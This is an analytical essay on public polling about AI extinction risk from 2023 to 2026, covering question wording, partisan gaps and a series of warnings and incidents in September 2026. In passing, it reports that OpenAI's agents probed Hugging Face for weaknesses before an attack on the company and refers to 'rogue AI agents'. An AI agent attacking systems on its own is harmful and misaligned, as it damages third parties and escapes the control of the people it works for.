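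One meeting is unlikely to be enough. The head of the think tank that declined to sign expects a single half-hour with a minister's chief of staff to achieve almost nothing, and thinks officials need to hear about a problem several times from people who don't work together. Half of ControlAI's audience signed after one briefing, but this is compatible with that view because signing takes a minute, whereas an issue has to compete with twenty others to become a minister's priority. A second organisation visiting the same office can therefore help, provided the official can recognise that both are describing the same danger.

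## Judging whether the Overton window has moved

ControlAI's signatures show that some politicians will sign a statement containing the word "extinction". A campaigner also needs to know whether politicians in general can now say and propose more than they could in 2023, and whether messages like hers contributed to any change.

### What would count as movement

Public belief is the easiest thing to measure, but only indirect evidence about the window. According to the Mackinac Center, politicians follow public belief, so belief should shift first, perhaps years before anyone in office acts on it. Salience also matters, because a politician gains little by agreeing with voters about an issue that few of them vote on.

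What politicians say under their own names is more direct evidence, though a few mavericks will say almost anything. A single legislator can also introduce a bill to make a point, so its introduction matters less than who supports it and whether a government gives it time for debate. The most convincing evidence would come from close elections. If candidates who called for strict limits on AI did no worse than similar candidates who kept quiet, the limits would be inside the window in Overton's original sense.

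### The same question since 2023

Polls taken years apart are comparable only if the question stays the same. The longest series on extinction comes from the pollster YouGov, which asks Americans how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". YouGov (2023) first asked this in April 2023. Of the 20,810 adults who answered, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, 46% in all.

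Critics thought earlier questions in that poll had pushed people towards worry, since one quoted an open letter about "profound risks to society and humanity". So a few days later YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 people. It asked about the letter afterwards, listed eight other threats alongside AI, and let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity, which 10% did. The total was again 46%.

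In the second poll, AI came fifth of the nine threats, well behind nuclear weapons and world war, which each concerned 66%. Yet only 43% were concerned about the human race ending from any cause. People evidently become more worried when a pollster names a specific threat, much as AI researchers gave higher estimates when a question mentioned loss of control. The 46% is therefore probably too high as a measure of unprompted worry, but this matters less for a trend, because every later poll had the same fault.

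Concern then fell. YouGov (2023) recorded 43% that November, and by the end of 2024 the figure was 36%, according to MarketingProfs. It was 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June, as YouGov (2025) reported. The June poll had a margin of error of about 4 points. If the March poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference between them is

√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points

so the 6-point rise only just exceeds what chance could produce. The 10-point fall from April 2023 to the end of 2024 is much safer, because the first sample was enormous.

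That fall counts against the idea that warnings steadily build concern. The pause letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement came out in the first half of 2023, and a year and a half later fewer people were concerned. Yet in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, the share who named AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction rose from 12% to 15% between April 2023 and April 2024. More people may have heard of the danger while fewer worried about it, perhaps because they had started using chatbots and nothing terrible had happened.

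YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026. A national average would largely hide the liberal shift. If liberals are about a quarter of adults, a 19-point rise among them adds only about five points to the total, a change that a single poll of 1,100 people could easily miss.

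### How wording makes the headline

Most figures reported in the news in 2025 and 2026 came from other questions. The table shows four polls about AI and the end of humanity.

| Poll | Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo and YouGov, October 2025 | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | Very or somewhat likely | 53% |
| The Argument, June 2026 | Is humanity likely to go extinct because of AI? | Likely | 27% |
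| Politico and Public First, September 2026 | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | Almost certain | 17% |
| | | Significant or greater | 37% |
| | | Moderate or greater | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |

(The questions are paraphrased.) The questions set very different standards, so the second and fourth rows don't show that fear nearly tripled over the summer. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can reasonably be "somewhat concerned", because the outcome would be so bad, but can hardly call it "likely". "Moderate risk" is vaguer still, since one respondent might mean a 5% chance and another 40%.

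The two polls that asked about likelihood also disagree, by 26 points. "Destroy humanity" may suggest a ruined civilisation as well as extinction. The Argument, an American magazine, sampled registered voters, while Yahoo and YouGov sampled all adults. Opinion may also have changed in the seven months between the polls, but belief is unlikely to have halved while other measures of worry were stable or rising.

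Wording mattered just as much in 2023. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reported that in August about three-quarters of voters in both parties told YouGov that AI could someday pose a threat to the existence of the human race. That was about 30 points more than the 46% who were "concerned" in April. A campaigner who compared Quinnipiac's 73% from 2026 with the April figure would find a large shift in opinion, but if she compared it with the August figure she would find none.

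Headline writers then overstate the answers. Android Central's *A poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* presented "somewhat likely" as a firm expectation. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) described the 73% who were concerned in the Quinnipiac poll as people who "fear" AI, though almost half of them were only somewhat concerned.

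Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) made the strongest claim, based on the 63% in the Politico poll. That poll asked people to judge a risk, and someone can judge a risk to be moderate without being terrified. YouGov's *AI* (2026) asked Americans in the spring how they felt about advances in AI and let them choose several words. Of those asked, 54% picked "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 23% "scared". The "now" in the headline is also unsupported, because it implies a comparison with an earlier poll that asked the same thing.

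### September 2026

Most of these polls took place during three unusual weeks. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". The Wall Street Journal covered the post within hours. The post had 104 million views by the next day, according to Hopkins (2026), in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*.

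Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, pointed out that this time important staff who were still at Anthropic publicly agreed. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. A warning is harder to dismiss as the complaint of a disgruntled former employee when a current manager endorses it. ABC7 San Francisco's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) also told readers that some developers believed AI could threaten human life by the end of the decade, so the public may hold the warning against those who gave it if 2030 passes quietly.

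A few days later Amodei published a long essay asking the leading American AI companies to cooperate in slowing down. Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed it. Public First ran its poll for Politico between 13 and 15 September, and the results came out on the 16th. The same day, The Express Tribune reported that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before the big attack on it.

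The federal government moved less than the companies did. President Trump dismissed warnings about existential risk and continued to treat AI as an economic priority, while members of both parties debated how to combine safeguards with competition against China. Kokotajlo testified to the Senate about swarms of AI agents that month. At the end of September, Trump held a summit with AI leaders, including representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI and the chip maker Nvidia. But Congress had passed no federal AI law by 30 October (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). The proposals that drew most attention that month were therefore voluntary ones from the industry.

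### What changed after the warnings

Broad attitudes to AI show little sign of a sudden change. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. That was about the same as in March, before the attack on Hugging Face, Coxon's post and Amodei's essay.

Views on the pace of AI were also steady. In January a Fox News survey found that 59% thought AI was moving too quickly, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In July YouGov put the figure at 63%. In October a poll by the Associated Press and the research group NORC put it at 64%, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Differences between the three pollsters could hide a change of a few points,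 but probably not a large one.

Worry about severe risks may have moved separately. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18 to 21 September, describes a fast rise in this worry. That is compatible with the Quinnipiac result, since someone can become more afraid of superintelligence without changing their mind about the chatbot they use for email.

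### Messages, incidents or AI itself

If concern about extinction did rise in 2026, the warnings are one possible cause. AI also became visibly more capable that year, AI agents attacked a real company, and Trump's enthusiasm for the technology gave his opponents a reason to distrust it. Quinnipiac's introduction to its results mentions "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", which combines a message and an incident.

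Timing could separate some of these causes. If a pollster put the same question to a few hundred people each day, a jump between 8 and 11 September would point to Coxon's post and its coverage, because AI did not become much more capable in three days. A slow rise over the year would fit progress in AI better. The attack on Hugging Face should have caused a separate jump earlier in the summer.

A panel study, which returns to the same people, could do more. In this invented example, a pollster interviews people in July and again in late September, and asks in the second interview whether they have heard about the resignation:

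| | Concerned in July | Concerned in September | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard about it | 40% | 55% | +15 |
| Had not heard about it | 35% | 42% | +7 |

Both groups lived through the same months of AI progress, so the pollster could attribute the 7 points to whatever affected everyone and the other 8 to the resignation. But people who follow AI news might have become more worried even without the resignation. She could check this by interviewing both groups once more before the summer, to see whether their views had been changing at the same rate.

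Comparing countries would also help, because people everywhere can use much the same AI models but see different news. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of warnings that reached Britain too, so a country whose newspapers didn't cover the resignation would make a better comparison.

Some of the necessary data already exist. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) put the same core questions about AI to about 1,300 American adults in February and March 2026, and again in June and July. It recruits people through random sampling, whereas YouGov's respondents volunteer to join its panel. A third round in the autumn would show how much answers had changed since July, but with samples of that size it could reliably detect only changes of about 5 points or more. It also couldn't separate the effects of different events in between.

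Even perfect data might not show how much of a rise in concern to credit to warnings and how much to incidents. Suppose a warning alone would have raised concern by 2 points and an incident alone by 3, but together they raised it by 12. The extra seven points couldn't be credited to either cause alone, because they depended on people having both the warning and an incident that made it believable. The response to the Hugging Face story in Engagious's focus groups suggests that something like this happens. Campaigners can therefore have an accurate explanation ready for when an incident occurs.

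### Belief without priority

In 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues claimed that years of warnings about existential risk had not mobilised the public. The best test of that claim since then is The Argument's survey of 3,008 registered voters, which ended on 3 June 2026. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% of all voters named AI among their two most important issues.

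A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI among their top two issues. Only about 2% thought it likely and did put AI there, so most of the 6% who ranked AI that highly must have had some other reason, such as concern about jobs. It would be unfair to say that the quarter who ranked other issues higher don't care about extinction. A voter who can't afford her rent may sensibly rank it above a danger she feels unable to affect.

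The claim therefore still held in June 2026, at least for priorities. Jain expects public opinion to move quickly once people feel AI's effects on their own lives, and compares AI to abortion. Polls had shown for years that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended it. One of Jain's colleagues worried that only a crisis would make AI a priority, which would be too late if the first crisis was the one people had been warning about.

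Nobody has published a repeat of that question since September. Until someone does, the large numbers from the autumn are evidence of what people believe, but very weak evidence of how they will vote. Mousicos suggested just before the November midterm elections that AI could influence who controlled Congress, but the survey behind this asked what voters thought of superintelligent AI, which is a poor guide to how much the issue affects their choice of candidate.

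### Slower, but not stopped

The Politico poll may overstate support for a halt, because it offered only two positions. In that poll, 48% said that AI was already "good enough" and that companies should pause its development, while 31% wanted them to continue. Quinnipiac offered four positions, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, also reports in its headline that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

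Some people who chose a pause in the Politico poll would probably have chosen a slowdown if it had been an option. The Quinnipiac poll found that more than three-quarters of Americans want AI companies to do less than they are doing, an unusual amount of agreement. But a politician who wants to avoid a fight with the industry can satisfy the largest group by promising a slowdown.

Banning superintelligence is a different proposal from stopping AI, and it may be more popular. Mousicos reports that in a late September survey of 1,000 registered voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette, 58% opposed companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it. But opposing something in a survey is easier than accepting the drawbacks of preventing it. When a Quinnipiac question did mention a drawback, 86% still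 supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI down.

The exact wording of a question about a pause seems to matter less than the list of options. In April 2023 YouGov randomly gave people one of three questions about a six-month pause. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% when the question mentioned the open letter's fears, and 60% when it also included the critics' reply. With about 333 people per version, the test could reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more, so it may have missed a modest effect of the letter's argument. The version with the letter had received 69% support in the larger poll a few days earlier, which suggests that the timing or the preceding questions made more difference than the argument.

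People who want to slow AI down may also fear a different danger from the one campaigners describe. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents doing harm on their own. Many of the 73% who were concerned about human survival were presumably thinking of people misusing AI. They might be satisfied with rules against misuse that would do nothing about loss of control.

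### A partisan gap

In 2023 Democrats and Republicans gave almost the same answers about AI and extinction. By 2026 they often did not.

| Answer | Date | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race | August 2023 | 75% | 78% |
| AI is one of the three most likely causes of human extinction | August 2025 | 12% | 18% |
| AI is advancing too quickly | July 2026 | 68% | 56% |
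| There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | September 2026 | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) |
| The risks of AI are very serious | September 2026 | 53% | 29% |

These are five different questions, so the rows don't form a trend. The second row, from YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is especially hard to interpret because people could choose only three causes. 56% of Democrats used one of their choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, so Democrats had fewer choices left for AI. The partisan gap also depends on how strong an answer has to be to count. It is widest for "very serious", while in the Politico poll Harris and Trump voters were equally likely to call AI's destruction of humanity almost certain.

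The best evidence of a real change is YouGov's series by ideology, because YouGov kept the question the same. The change seems fairly recent. A University of Wisconsin–Madison report (2026) concluded from a survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025 that AI was "not a polarized issue". After the Politico poll came out, Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* still reported little difference between the parties.

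Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff study how new issues become polarised. Polarisation is a danger for campaigners because it may make AI risk easier for politicians in one party to discuss but harder for those in the other. A Republican who privately worries about superintelligence will find it harder to say so if her voters regard the subject as a liberal cause. A law that depends on one party's support may also not survive the next election.

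Conservatives have not yet turned against the warnings. A backlash would have lowered concern among them, but it stayed level between 2023 and 2026. Even among Trump voters, 44% preferred a pause and 40% preferred to continue, so a Republican who supported a pause would not obviously be going against her own side.

It is also unclear whether extinction messages caused the gap. Liberals may instead be responding to Trump, a president they dislike who promotes AI and appears with the heads of AI companies. If so, their concern should have started rising after he took office in January 2025, and it might fall under a Democrat who was equally enthusiastic about AI. The first prediction could be checked if YouGov published its results by ideology for every poll in the series.

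### What people in power now say

British politicians have gone further than American ones on existential risk from AI, although their government rejected a ban on superintelligence. The US president dismisses the danger, but senators now invite witnesses to describe how companies could lose control of AI. At the 2023 hearing, Senator Blumenthal assumed that Altman's fear for humanity's existence was about jobs.

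The biggest change in language has come from the companies. In 2023 Altman told the senators only that AI could "go quite wrong". On 30 November 2026 he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The companies would raise the limits over time, but only after showing they had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

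It is now much easier for a legislator to say that the world might be better off without superintelligence, because she can cite the head of OpenAI and it will be difficult to call her a crank. But about a quarter of Americans in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders issue such warnings as marketing. Executives also don't have to win elections, and the proposal leaves it to companies to agree on the limits, so a legislator would still have to find out for herself whether she could vote for a binding law and keep her seat.
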